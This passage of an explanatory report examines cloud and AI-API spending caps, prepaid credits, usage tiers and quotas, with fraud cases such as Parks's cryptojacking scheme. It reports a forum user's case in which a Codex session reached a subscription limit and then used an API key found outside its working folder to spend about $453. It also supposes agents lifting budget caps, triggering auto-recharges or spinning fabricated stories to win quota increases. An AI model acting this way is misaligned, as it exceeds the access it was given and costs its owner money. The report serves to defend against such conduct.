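An agent with its owner's permissions can do anything in the middle column. If it has been told to finish a job and gets an error because the budget has run out, it may treat the cap as another error to fix. Google makes this fairly easy, because it offers the API for managing caps and also emails billing administrators and project owners instructions for lifting a cap that has taken effect. An agent that manages its owner's inbox would receive those instructions. Under AWS's instructions, the owner removes a limit through a web page, but many agents can use a browser.

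The remedy is to give the agent fewer permissions than the owner has. On Google Cloud, changing spend caps requires a separate permission, so the owner can let an agent use Gemini without letting it change the caps. On AWS, anyone with access to a project can see its spend limit but only an owner can manage it, so the agent shouldn't be an owner. In *A billing alert is not a spending limit*, advice from a British consultancy, Heaton (2026) recommends giving each automated tool its own key and limit, and keeping experiments in a separate project. The agent also shouldn't be able to create projects, since a new one would have no cap.

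Larger customers of AWS can keep the controls in a different account from the agent. A company with several AWS accounts runs them from a management account, which can impose policies on the others. If the agent works in one of the other accounts, a budget action in the management account can block new launches there, and the agent can't reverse it. This resembles the US rule that a broker, not its customer, must control the customer's limit. But according to Convective, such an action can't stop servers already running in the agent's account.

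Convective also recommends a policy that blocks every region the customer doesn't use, which limits how fast an agent can spend. With the earlier example's quota of 100 vCPUs in each of 20 regions, at 5 cents per vCPU per hour, an agent can spend $100 an hour, or $1,000 in ten hours. If the policy leaves only two regions open, the agent can spend at most $100 in ten hours.

AWS could take some of these decisions away from the owner. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes rules in the new version of AWS that even a project's owner can't change. These rules protect settings AWS has chosen, but AWS says an owner can still remove a spend limit at any time. At re:Invent, the company also previewed Greenlight, a service that holds agents to rules written by their owner's company. Faisal (2026), in *AWS re:Invent*, describes them as rules an agent can't change. If they can also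 cover billing settings, an owner could give an agent broad access and still prevent it from changing the cap.

### Should a cap be the default?

Neither Amazon nor Google turns its cap on unless the customer asks. Willison, a software developer who writes widely read commentary on AI, thinks the caps should be on by default. He argues that coding agents have made it very easy to start something that costs money, and that a warning email sent at midnight doesn't help a customer who is asleep. He wants every service that charges by usage to stop and return errors when a customer's spending reaches a set budget. Customers could tick a box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges.

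Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want their applications to start failing because of a budget, but he argues that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He offers no evidence for this preference, and people who look after business systems tend to be more careful. Convective makes cutoffs automatic for test accounts but requires a person's approval for live ones, because shutting down a live system over a cost alert is "just a different outage". AWS designed its limits for experiments and learning, and suggests them for live systems only where a brief pause is acceptable. Microsoft tells customers to remove Azure's limit if they have services they don't want disrupted.

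Heaton points out that either the service stops or the bill grows, and that the right choice depends on the service. Suppose an online shop makes $1,000 an hour in profit, and a fault adds $200 an hour to its cloud bill for ten hours before anyone notices. The shop loses $2,000 without a cap, but $10,000 with a cap that shuts it down for those ten hours. For a hobby project that earns nothing, the same cap saves $2,000 and causes only some inconvenience.

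The shop might still want a high cap. If it normally spends $1,500 a month on computing, a cap of $15,000 would probably never trigger on a busy day but would still limit the damage from a stolen key or an agent that starts hundreds of servers. Much of the disagreement is about caps set close to normal spending.

Mistakes in the provider's own figures are a better argument against automatic cutoffs. *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that a fault in July 2026 showed some AWS customers estimated bills of billions of dollars when they owed a few cents. Amazon said that the estimates didn't reflect actual usage or charges, but a cap that relied on them would have shut these customers down, however high they had set it. Google's caps act faster but also rely on estimates, so they may be more likely to stop a customer by mistake. A mistaken stop is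 a nuisance for a hobbyist, but a hospital or a payments company would need a person to check before anything shut down.

Businesses do worry about bills. According to 何, a report by the data software company Cloudera found that 89% of companies had cut back or redesigned AI projects because of cost. That figure is about cost in general, so it doesn't show that those companies would accept an outage to avoid a surprise bill.

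Willison's proposal also allows for the objection, since a business could tick the box. A default mainly affects people who never look at their billing settings. Many are beginners or people whose agent set up the service, and few run anything that has to stay online all night. A hard cap by default seems clearly right for new personal accounts and test projects. Azure has long worked this way for free accounts, although the cap disappears when the customer starts paying.

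Businesses with established accounts, however, should have to choose whether to have a cap. If AWS suddenly switched one on by default for all of them, some would find out when their websites went down. A small firm with nobody on call at weekends might reasonably choose the cap. Heaton points out that most businesses have never sorted their services into those that should stop and those that must stay up, so by default everything keeps running, including services nobody is watching.

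## Prepaid credits and usage tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Cloud customers usually have no spending cap by default, but OpenAI and Anthropic start most customers of their hosted models with two caps. Customers can spend only the credits they have bought, and the company sets a monthly limit. These caps restrict spending less than they appear to, because an account can buy more credits automatically, and at OpenAI buying credits raises the monthly limit.

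### Buying credits, and buying them again

OpenAI sells prepaid credits in amounts of at least $5. They last a year, or 180 days if the customer bought them in Japan after 13 November 2026. According to OpenAI, an account's maximum balance depends on its "trust tier", which reflects its usage and payment history. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes much the same system, in which customers buy credits on a billing page, can use them immediately, and lose any that remain after a year. Neither company normally gives refunds. Some organisations arrange monthly invoices with Anthropic's sales team, and some older OpenAI accounts also pay monthly.

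Each call to a model reduces the balance by the price of its tokens. If the customer's program disconnects partway through a request that would have succeeded, Anthropic still charges for it, so shutting down a runaway agent doesn't cancel the charge for the call it was making.

OpenAI warns customers not to rely on their prepaid balance as an instant cutoff, because calls can keep going through for a while after the credits run out. During that time OpenAI is lending to the customer, and it may not be repaid if the customer never buys credits again. Card disputes carry a similar risk, because OpenAI removes the disputed amount of credit from the account but can't take back computing the customer has already used.

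With auto-recharge, the customer chooses the balance that triggers a purchase and the balance to restore. Suppose an account holds $100, and its owner has told OpenAI to bring the balance back up to $100 whenever it falls to $10. If an agent spends $50 an hour, OpenAI charges the owner's card $90 every hour and 48 minutes. After 24 hours, the agent has spent $1,200 and OpenAI has charged the card 13 times.

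An optional monthly limit on recharges would have helped. With a $300 limit, OpenAI would have made three charges of $90 and one of $30, and the agent would have run out of credit after spending $400 in eight hours. But this limit doesn't count credits that somebody buys manually, and it doesn't stop the agent from spending credits already in the account.

Anthropic's customers, unlike OpenAI's, have to turn auto-recharge on themselves, and only people with an administrator or billing role can buy credits. Once auto-recharge is on, however, anyone with an API key can trigger a purchase by using up the balance, including an agent with no access to the billing page.

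### The tiers

An account's usage tier sets its monthly spending limit and its request limits. The table compares the tiers in OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits* with Google's tiers for its Gemini models.

| Company | Tier | Monthly limit | How a customer gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free | $100 | Lives in a supported country |
| OpenAI | Build | $500 | Has bought $5 of credits in total |
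| OpenAI | Launch | $5,000 | Has bought $100 of credits in total |
| OpenAI | Grow | $200,000 | Has bought $500 of credits in total |
| Anthropic | Start | $500 | Anthropic assigns it |
| Anthropic | Build | $1,000 | Anthropic assigns it or approves a request |
| Anthropic | Scale | $200,000 | Anthropic assigns it or approves a request |
| Anthropic | Custom | None | Negotiates with Anthropic |
| Google | Tier 1 | $250 | Links a billing account |
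| Google | Tier 2 | $2,000 | Has paid $100 and waited three days |
| Google | Tier 3 | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | Has paid $1,000 and waited 30 days |

Anthropic also has an Evaluation tier, with lower limits than Start, for new organisations and those that have used its models very little. The lower limits are meant to prevent fraud and abuse, and Anthropic raises them automatically as the organisation builds up a history.

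Google counts spending on any of its cloud services toward a higher tier, so a company that has rented servers from Google for years could qualify for Tier 3 before it makes its first call to Gemini. Google says it may, in rare cases, refuse an upgrade to a customer who meets the conditions.

Customers can set their own spending limits below the providers' caps. OpenAI added hard spend limits on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and customers can set them for a whole organisation or for one project. These limits can take effect a little late, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*. Anthropic lets a customer choose any limit up to its tier's cap. A customer that reaches its own limit can raise or remove it to restore service, but one that reaches Anthropic's cap has to wait until the first of the next month or persuade Anthropic to raise it.

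Separate rate limits cap usage per minute, so a program that reaches one only has to slow down. In OpenAI's Build tier, a customer can use a million tokens a minute on GPT-6.1 Sol, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI charges $2 for a million input tokens (the text sent to the model) and $10 for a million output tokens (the text it writes). An agent that uses nine input tokens for every output token pays an average of $2.80 per million tokens, ignoring discounts for repeated input. Running constantly at the rate limit, it would spend $2.80 a minute, or about $121,000 over a 30-day month. That is more than 240 times the tier's monthly spending limit, so the rate limit does very little to restrain monthly spending.

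The limit on tokens per minute does restrict how far an agent can overspend its prepaid balance. If OpenAI took ten minutes to notice that the balance had run out, an agent in the Build tier could spend $28 in that time. In the Grow tier, which allows 40 million tokens a minute on the same model, it could spend $1,120.

Google limits overspending more directly. A Tier 1 account can spend no more than $10 in any ten minutes, although Google doesn't apply this limit to every account. Google takes about ten minutes to enforce its monthly caps, so a Tier 1 customer subject to the ten-minute limit should exceed the monthly cap by only about $10, plus the cost of requests already running.

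### How quickly a new customer can rise

Most OpenAI customers who pay in advance can reach only one of its monthly spending limits, the $200,000 limit in the Grow tier, because OpenAI automatically moves customers up a tier when they have bought enough credits. A customer in the Build tier has bought less than $100 of credits, so it can't reach that tier's $500 limit unless OpenAI has given it free credits. A customer in Launch can't reach the $5,000 limit with purchased credits either, because it moves to Grow by the time it has bought $500 of them.

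OpenAI can, however, approve a different limit for a particular organisation, and customers who pay monthly don't need to buy credits first. Since 28 October, OpenAI has also offered eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in free credits, and a subscriber who uses them could reach the Build limit.

An agent could move an account to a higher usage tier without anyone intending it. Suppose the owner has bought $5 of credits and left auto-recharge on, without a monthly limit. OpenAI describes recharges as automatic credit purchases, so they presumably count toward the next tier. If the agent uses GPT-6.1 Sol at the full rate for the Build tier, it will take about 34 minutes to use enough credits to bring total purchases to $100, which moves the account to Launch. There it can spend four times as fast, so the next $400 takes about 36 minutes, and the account reaches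 Grow about 70 minutes after the agent started.

It would probably take longer in practice. OpenAI caps the size of each recharge by trust tier, and it advises customers with heavy traffic to increase that traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. The bank might also block the card after several charges in an hour. But these obstacles would hardly delay a person who bought $500 of credits on the first day, if the trust tier allowed a balance that large.

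OpenAI used to make customers wait before they could move to a higher usage tier. A customer reported in *Using limit / monthy limit*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that a $5 purchase gave a monthly limit of $100. The next tier required more than $50 in payments and a seven-day wait, according to a reply in the thread. The top tier required $1,000 and 30 days, according to *What is tier system in one ai*, another thread on the forum. OpenAI cut the number of tiers from five to three on 6 October 2026, and the current tiers have no waiting periods. The waits may have had more to do with a shortage of computing than with safety, as one forum member guessed, but they also gave cardholders time to notice unexpected charges.

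Google still makes new customers wait for higher spending limits. If a new customer pays Google $1,000 on 1 March, its limit is $250 for the first three days and then $2,000 until the end of the month, however much more it pays. A customer that pays OpenAI $1,000 on the same day can spend up to $200,000 in March.

Customers can't move to a higher tier by making a deposit or purchase, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* Anthropic assigns tiers based on how an organisation has used its models and whether the account is in good standing. A customer using at least half of its current limits can ask for higher ones. This resembles the rule for brokers, where only the broker's own staff can raise a client's limit, except that Anthropic also moves some customers to higher tiers automatically.

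A customer might still move up Anthropic's tiers quickly. If the 50% rule applies to the monthly limit, a customer in Start can ask for Build after spending $250 in a month, and a customer in Build can ask for Scale after spending $500. If Anthropic agreed both times, the limit would go from $500 to $200,000 before the customer had ever spent more than $500 in a month.

In dollars, tier limits restrain new customers much more than established ones. The highest published limit is 400 times the lowest paid one at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least 80 times at Google. But how long new customers stay restrained varies widely by provider. A self-funded agent with $10,000 would need 20 months to spend it at Anthropic if it stayed in the Start tier. At OpenAI it could soon spend it all, and would run out of money long before it reached the monthly limit.

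An agent that works on an established customer's account gets whatever limit the customer has already earned, so it doesn't have to build up any history of its own.

### One user's $453 day

In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that an AI agent spent about $453 on calls to OpenAI's models on 19 July 2026 without being asked to. The user had split a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and told each one to continue until its part was finished. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has its own usage limit. The user's instructions didn't mention paid API calls because the user hadn't planned to use them.

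By the user's account, one session reached the subscription limit and then wrote programs that called OpenAI's models directly. The programs used an API key from a settings file that belonged to the user's own application, several folders above the session's working folder. They could also switch to Google's Gemini models, using a second key from the same file. Google billed for those calls too, but the user couldn't separate the charges from those for the application's normal use.

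The programs made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens. Auto-recharge charged the card three times, for a total of $329.25. The user had set a $600 spend limit for the organisation, alerts at 80% and 100% of that amount, and a $600 monthly limit on recharges. The bill for July came to $812.47.

The spend limit probably failed because it was only an alert. OpenAI introduced hard spend limits three days after the incident. The recharge limit may have worked as designed, since three charges totalling $329.25 fit within $600 if earlier recharges that month came to less than about $270. The user saw nothing unusual in Codex's request log, which didn't include calls made by the programs the session had written. They discovered the spending on the billing page.

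This is one user's report, although the user supports it with billing records, screenshots and parts of the session's transcript. OpenAI's support team confirmed that calls made in this way would count as paid API use. An OpenAI employee later apologised on the forum and said the company was looking into the case, but didn't confirm what had happened.

The order of events is also uncertain. The user's references place the code for one of the programs at the start of the saved transcript and the message about the subscription limit at the end, so the session may have started using the paid key before it reached the limit. If so, the limit didn't prompt the agent to look for another way to continue, and the agent spent the owner's money while it still had free use left.

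Another forum member suggested that Codex should ask for permission to spend a fixed sum before moving from a subscription to paid calls. The user replied that this wouldn't have stopped the programs, because they ran outside Codex and needed only the key. That seems right, so the owner has to keep the key where the agent can't read it or make sure that only a small amount can be spent with it. Today the user could put the application in its own project with a hard spend limit. Since September, OpenAI has also let customers set expiry dates on new project keys, which would help with keys that people leave in old settings files.

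OpenAI's usage tier would not have stopped $453 of spending in one day, because an account that has bought $500 of credits now has a monthly limit of $200,000.

### What a monthly limit buys

At GPT-6.1 Sol's prices, the 62.2 million tokens in the Codex case would have cost about $172, again ignoring discounts. The user's bill was much higher because the programs used GPT-5.5, an older model. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that OpenAI released in September, would have processed as many tokens for less than $9, though it might not have done the job as well.

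The table shows what an agent can buy at these prices under two of the monthly limits, if it uses nine input tokens for every output token.

| Monthly limit | GPT-6.1 Sol ($2.80 per million tokens) | GPT-6 Luna ($0.14 per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (Build) | 179 million tokens | 3.6 billion tokens |
| $200,000 (Grow) | 71 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the Grow limit would cover more than 1,100 days like the one in the Codex case. A single account running at the full rate for that tier could reach the limit in about 30 hours.

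The same limit will probably buy much more next year. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard test, has been falling. It looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different times on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the result as a 13-fold fall each year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the average fall since 2023 as about 47% a quarter.

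If that continues, a $500 limit will buy as much a year from now as $6,500 buys today. To keep the limit equally strict, a provider would have to cut it to about $38. OpenAI has instead raised the monthly limit that comes with a $5 purchase from $100 to $500.

The fall varies widely between tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do about as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) puts this fall at roughly 725-fold. At a rate of 13-fold a year, it would have been less than 50-fold. Earlier estimates are both above and below Epoch AI's figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold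 on another. Even at the slowest of these rates, a $500 limit would buy as much after a year as about $1,600 does today.

An agent benefits from the whole fall in prices only if it switches to cheaper models as they appear and keeps doing the same kind of work. An agent that always needs the most capable model may get little more for its money. An agent that rents machines also benefits less, because the cost of a given benchmark score has fallen about six times as fast as the price of compute, according to Roodman and Bye. Falling prices don't loosen a vCPU quota, because it limits machines instead of dollars, though a better model may still get more work out of the same machine.

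## Quotas the provider sets, and the Parks fraud

A quota on machines works more like a broker's pre-trade check than a spending cap does, because AWS checks the quota before a machine starts and refuses any launch that would exceed it. But a quota limits only how much a customer can run at once, so total spending can keep growing. A customer with a quota of 5 vCPUs, at 5 cents an hour each, can spend $180 every 30 days, indefinitely.

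Quotas matter most when the customer pays afterwards, because the quota then limits how large an unpaid bill can grow. Charles O. Parks III of Omaha persuaded two cloud providers to raise his limits in 2021 and did not pay for more than $3.5 million of computing.

### Five vCPUs and no GPUs

AWS sets separate quotas for each account, in each region, for each group of machine families. Ordinary servers share one quota, which is 5 vCPUs by default, according to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. The default is zero for machines with GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models) and for machines with Amazon's own AI chips. A new customer can therefore rent one server with four vCPUs, but not one with eight, and can't rent a GPU until AWS raises the quota.

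AWS's *Amazon EC2 FAQs* still lists much higher defaults of 1,152 vCPUs for ordinary servers and 128 for each of the two main GPU families, though it warns that new accounts may start lower. New accounts do seem to start lower. In *Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge*, a post on AWS's support forum, a customer describes asking for a small GPU machine a few hours after opening an account. AWS refused because the account's limit for that family was zero.

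The low figure goes back some years. When AWS began counting quotas in vCPUs, the software company Cloudsoft found a quota of 5 in one of its accounts that had never run a server. AWS's support staff explained that such limits "help you gradually ramp up activity" and make large, unexpected bills less likely. Cloudsoft's *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits* (2019) estimates that using 1,152 vCPUs would cost about $44,000 a month in one region. At the same price, 5 vCPUs cost about $190. AWS wasn't consistently cautious, though. After the change, another of Cloudsoft's lightly used accounts had quotas that would have allowed about $570,000 of spending a month in one region.

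AWS measures GPU quotas in vCPUs, so a quota doesn't correspond to a fixed number of GPUs. A quota of 8 vCPUs in the G family, which AWS recommends for graphics and smaller AI jobs, is enough for two g4dn.xlarge machines with one GPU each. The P family is for training and running large models. The table shows what a customer could run with a P quota of 192 vCPUs, using the vCPU counts in AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*.

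| Machine | vCPUs each | Nvidia GPUs each | Machines within the quota | Total GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p4d.24xlarge | 96 | 8 A100s | 2 | 16 |
| p5.4xlarge | 16 | 1 H100 | 12 | 12 |
| p6-b200.48xlarge | 192 | 8 B200s | 1 | 8 |

The B200 is the newest of these chips and the A100 is the oldest. Judging by peak speeds, eight B200s can do over three times as much arithmetic as sixteen A100s, so a customer with an unchanged quota gets more computing whenever it moves to a newer machine. AWS lets customers switch between machines in the same family without asking again. The old default of 128 vCPUs would have been too small for even one B200 machine.

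Google Cloud generally counts GPUs by model and region, and also limits a project's total across all regions. Azure counts vCPUs by machine family, as AWS does, and also limits the total vCPUs in a region. Google's cross-region limit makes it stricter than AWS in this respect, because an AWS customer can collect a separate GPU quota in every region. A Google customer would need more projects to exceed that limit, and Google limits the number of projects too.

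### How a quota rises

AWS raises quotas automatically as a customer uses more, but it doesn't publish how much use is needed for an increase of a given size. If it doubled an agent's quota each time the agent used 80% of it, ten increases would take the agent from 5 vCPUs to 5,120. To get the last increase, the agent would have to run 2,048 vCPUs, which would cost about $102 an hour at 5 cents per vCPU-hour. That is expensive, but AWS describes these increases as a response to use, and under postpaid billing the use comes before the payment. A customer who doesn't intend to pay might therefore still get them.

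A customer can request an increase on a web page or have a program send the request. Small increases usually go through automatically and larger ones go to AWS's support staff, according to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*. The staff can approve the request, refuse it or grant part of it, and an increase may take a couple of days to arrive. AWS can also grant more than the customer requested. When Cloudsoft asked it to raise a quota of 5 vCPUs to 100, AWS raised it to 640. At Cloudsoft's prices, the new quota let an account with no history of running servers spend about $24,000 a month on them, while the requested quota would have allowed less than $4,000. Cloudsoft's other accounts with AWS may have helped.

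Software is taking over more of these approvals. Support staff used to review each request to adjust quotas for DynamoDB, an AWS database, but customers now get approval within minutes, according to AWS's *Amazon DynamoDB now supports auto-approval of quota adjustments* (2025). In November 2025, AWS extended its quota monitoring service to raise quotas as well, so that customers would not have to watch their usage "constantly" (AWS, 2025). Once customers turn the service on, it requests an increase for them when they have used more than 80% of a quota, and again above 95%, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*. It covers only quotas that AWS is willing to approve by software.

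An agent on its owner's account could set off these automatic requests for quota increases just by using more machines, much as it can trigger an auto-recharge by spending credits. The owner can prevent this by leaving the automatic requests off, or by excluding the quotas for expensive machines. The agent also shouldn't have permission to request increases itself.

Cloudsoft advises customers to have AWS cut their quotas to zero for regions and machine types they don't plan to use. For an owner worried about a runaway agent, this is probably better protection than a spending cap because it leaves no overshoot. The agent also can't undo it unless it can request quota increases.

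AWS tells applicants little about how it decides. In its FAQ, the company asks for a "use case", an explanation of what the machines are for, and AWS suggests naming the machine types and saying whether they will run at the same time. The software applies "predefined criteria", according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, but doesn't give detailed reasons when it refuses. A customer it turns down can apply to the support staff, who can consider more of the customer's circumstances and may approve the request.

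Google says a little more about what it looks for, at least when a customer wants more projects. On the request form, it asks why the customer needs them and suggests including the IDs of other projects the customer has paid for or the name of a contact in Google's sales team. A Google employee then reviews the request. Past payments are good evidence that a customer will pay again, and they are harder to fake than a business plan.

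### Approval doesn't reserve a machine

A customer with a quota of 192 vCPUs has permission to rent a B200 machine, but AWS may not have one free. Shortages are most likely for large groups of the newest GPUs, so they would probably limit an agent trying to train a big model long before an agent that wanted a single GPU to run a small model.

Customers who can't risk a shortage can reserve machines, but AWS limits this with quotas too. An ordinary capacity reservation counts toward the customer's quota even if the machines sit unused, so customers can't reserve more than they are allowed to run. AWS also sells Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPU machines for a fixed period that the customer pays for in advance. These have their own quotas, and AWS Fundamentals, an independent guide to the service, lists a default of zero for two types of AI machine. An agent with enough money to reserve these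 machines would still need AWS's approval first.

AWS also rents out spare "spot" machines at a discount and takes them back when it needs them. Spot machines and ordinary rentals have separate vCPU quotas, so for an agent whose work can survive interruptions, the limit in each region is the sum of the two.

Nobody can rely on a hardware shortage to restrain an agent. Shortages ease when providers install more hardware or demand falls, and they hold back a hospital as much as a fraudster. In 2021, when gamers were struggling to find graphics cards in shops, Parks had no trouble getting GPUs from the cloud.

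### Ten thousand students who didn't exist

Parks ran his scheme from January to August 2021. According to *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), an announcement by the US Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, he opened accounts with two well-known cloud providers using various names, companies and email addresses. He used their machines to mine Ether, Litecoin and Monero, running calculations for each cryptocurrency's network in return for new coins.

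Prosecutors didn't name the providers, but the indictment places one in Seattle and the other in Redmond, Washington. The data centre trade news site DCD notes that these locations match Amazon and Microsoft. The Seattle company lost $2.5 million and the Redmond company more than $969,000.

Parks had to ask for the GPUs he needed. The indictment alleges that he repeatedly asked the Seattle company for access to "powerful and expensive" GPU machines and then launched tens of thousands of them (quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Alleged cryptojacking scheme consumed $3.5M of stolen computing to make just $1M*, 2024). He told one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously". Prosecutors later said that neither the company nor the students existed (*Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking”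 Scheme*).

He also talked the providers into deferred billing, which let him pay later than usual. As the unpaid balances grew, the providers asked about them and about his suspicious usage, and Parks "deflected" the questions. Prosecutors haven't explained exactly what he said to get the extra computing, or why the providers accepted his answers.

Parks had five accounts with the Seattle company, and twice he was using a new one within a day of the company suspending the last for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", according to Reddick in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. The company evidently didn't connect the new accounts with the suspended ones, although some of his email addresses came from companies called MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC.

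Parks mined a little over $970,000 of cryptocurrency, or about 28 cents for every dollar of computing. At those prices, mining on rented machines was profitable only if he didn't pay the bill. He spent the proceeds on a Mercedes-Benz, jewellery and first-class travel, and moved some of the money into a company bank account that he used to secure a $75,000 loan, according to SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million*. In a 2022 YouTube video, he said he had spent the first ten days of the previous year writing a "crypto script" and "didn't work the rest of the year".

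Police arrested him in April 2024. He faced charges of wire fraud, money laundering and unlawful monetary transactions, and in December 2024 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, as the US Attorney's Office announced in *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. In August 2025, Judge Eric Komitee sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes. The judge postponed setting restitution, the money Parks must repay his victims, and prosecutors don't appear to have announced an amount since.

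### A quota increase is a loan

Before a provider approves a higher quota for a postpaid customer, it should work out how much it could lose. The largest possible debt is roughly:

largest unpaid bill = monthly spending the quota allows × months until the provider cuts the customer off

Suppose a customer's quota allows $2,000 of spending a month. The provider charges the customer's card at the end of the first month, the charge fails, and the provider closes the account two weeks later. By then the customer can owe $3,000. If the provider had raised the quota tenfold and agreed to wait two more months for payment, the customer could spend $20,000 a month for three and a half months and owe $70,000, about 23 times as much. The effects of the two concessions multiply, even though each might look reasonable to the employee who grants it.

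Parks obtained both, and cost the Seattle company an average of $500,000 per account. At today's default quota of 5 vCPUs, and 5 cents per vCPU per hour, an account would take more than 200 years to run up that much in one region. A low starting quota protects the provider well until somebody agrees to raise it, so the provider depends on that decision being sound.

A broker would have had to look into Parks's business before setting his limit, but the provider seems to have accepted a description it could have checked. A training company with room for 10,000 students would normally have a website, staff and some customers. It also wouldn't keep thousands of GPUs mining. The provider must have noticed something wrong with his usage, because it asked him about it. Accepting his answers was arguably a worse mistake than the first approval, since by then he had also stopped paying.

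Providers have less reason than brokers to be careful. If a client can't pay for $3.5 million of shares, the broker has to find the money. A provider loses less than $3.5 million when a customer doesn't pay a bill of that size, because part of the price is profit and some of the machines might otherwise have stood idle. The provider also wants to sell computing. The AWS staff who review large quota requests work in customer support, and they probably welcomed a request from a fast-growing training company.

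A language model could easily produce a similar story about a training company. It could also write a different one for each account and reply politely to every email about an overdue bill. Parks had to do this himself, at least in 2021. A provider that relies on written explanations should expect many more convincing ones. Asking for a deposit before granting GPU quotas would work better against an agent that doesn't intend to pay.

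This kind of quota would do little to restrain an agent that pays its bills. A self-funded agent that pays on time is a good credit risk, and a provider deciding whether to lend to it would sensibly raise its quota. If Parks had paid for the computing, the providers would probably have been much less interested in his students.

### How much the case says about 2026

*Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington, describes an alleged fraud very similar to Parks's. Prosecutors accuse Ho Jun Jia of opening accounts with the stolen identity and credit card of a well-known video-game developer, then persuading providers to give him more computing power and deferred billing. They say he used more than $5 million of computing without paying for it between October 2017 and February 2018, and was briefly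 one of AWS's largest customers by volume of data. They also say the developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone noticed the fraud.

If the Seattle company in the Parks case was Amazon, it made the same two concessions to another cryptocurrency miner three years later. That suggests a weakness in how it approved customers at the time, not just one employee's mistake.

Neither case is much of a guide to what would happen now. The Seattle company suspended Parks repeatedly during the eight months, and its failure was to let him back in. Courts also see only the frauds that got through. AWS and Microsoft may have rejected hundreds of applicants whose stories they didn't believe for every one like Parks, and without that number nobody can say how good the checks were even in 2021.

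The fraud has also become less attractive because Ethereum, the network behind Ether, stopped using miners in September 2022, which removed what was then the most profitable use for stolen GPUs. But many more people now want GPUs to run AI models, so a fraudster has other ways to profit from them.

AWS increasingly uses software to approve quota increases, which could make fraud harder or easier. A story about 10,000 students won't change the result when software applies fixed criteria, and AWS says the software may be stricter than its support staff. But if the criteria depend mainly on past use and payment, a patient fraudster can meet them. Banks call this bust-out fraud, in which a borrower pays small bills on time until the credit limit is high, then borrows the full amount and disappears. An agent could do this on many accounts at once, and each would look like a growing business until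 the last month.

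## Checks on new accounts: the PurpleUrchin campaign

Parks needed only a handful of accounts, because he persuaded providers to raise the limits on them. A South African group that security researchers call Automated Libra instead opened more than 130,000 accounts, each of which could use very little computing, in a cryptocurrency mining campaign known as PurpleUrchin. A quota or spending cap on one account doesn't limit the others, so providers had to rely on checks at sign-up and on noticing bad accounts afterwards.

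### What a new customer has to show

In August 2026, AWS still required a payment method from new customers, to verify their identity and prevent abuse. In the sign-up it launched in October, which it is still releasing gradually, most new customers only log in with a Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account, confirm an email address with a one-time code, and enter a name, a password and contact details. AWS sometimes also asks for a payment method and places a $1 hold on it, but it doesn't publish what prompts the request. A coding agent can go through this sign-up for its user, as Ganglani describes in *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (2026).

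AWS doesn't need the card because new customers start on a free plan, where they can't run up a bill. When the free credit runs out, AWS suspends the account until the customer upgrades to a paid plan. AWS can therefore lose no more than the credit on one free account, so the bigger risk is someone who opens thousands of them.

To prevent this, AWS gives each customer free credit on only one account. Anyone who has or has had an AWS account must enter payment details and start on the paid plan. In *Accidentally selected paid plan instead of free tier plan*, a post on AWS's support forum, a student who seems to have made an honest mistake describes clicking the wrong button, closing the account and opening another with a different email address. AWS offered only the paid plan the second time, so it had evidently recognised the student from something other than the email.

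Google still requires a card or another payment method before a free trial begins. It places a hold of up to $1 and, in some countries, also checks the customer's bank account. It refuses a trial to anyone who has had one before or has ever paid for Google Cloud, Firebase (its platform for building apps) or its mapping service for developers.

A $1 hold shows that a card works, but not that the person using it owns it or could pay a $1,000 bill. Providers check a customer's ability to pay more closely when the customer wants monthly invoices. A new account can't meet Google's requirements for these, described earlier, and a buyer who spreads purchases over a hundred accounts will find them harder to meet, because no single account builds up the record they require. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* says that customers who want to pay on invoice terms must use the older "advanced" sign-up, but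 doesn't explain how AWS reviews their credit. These checks are separate from the legal identity checks that banks carry out.

A customer's address also affects how much computing a new AWS account can rent. AWS uses the contact details to choose a region for the account, and customers can't add other regions until they move to the paid plan and turn on advanced features. Until then, the account has only that region's quota.

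### What a free account can buy

The table shows the trial credit each of the three largest cloud providers offered in 2026. The Azure figures come from Aleinikov (2026), *AWS Free Tier vs Google Cloud vs Azure*.

| Provider | Free credit | Time to use it | What the customer can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
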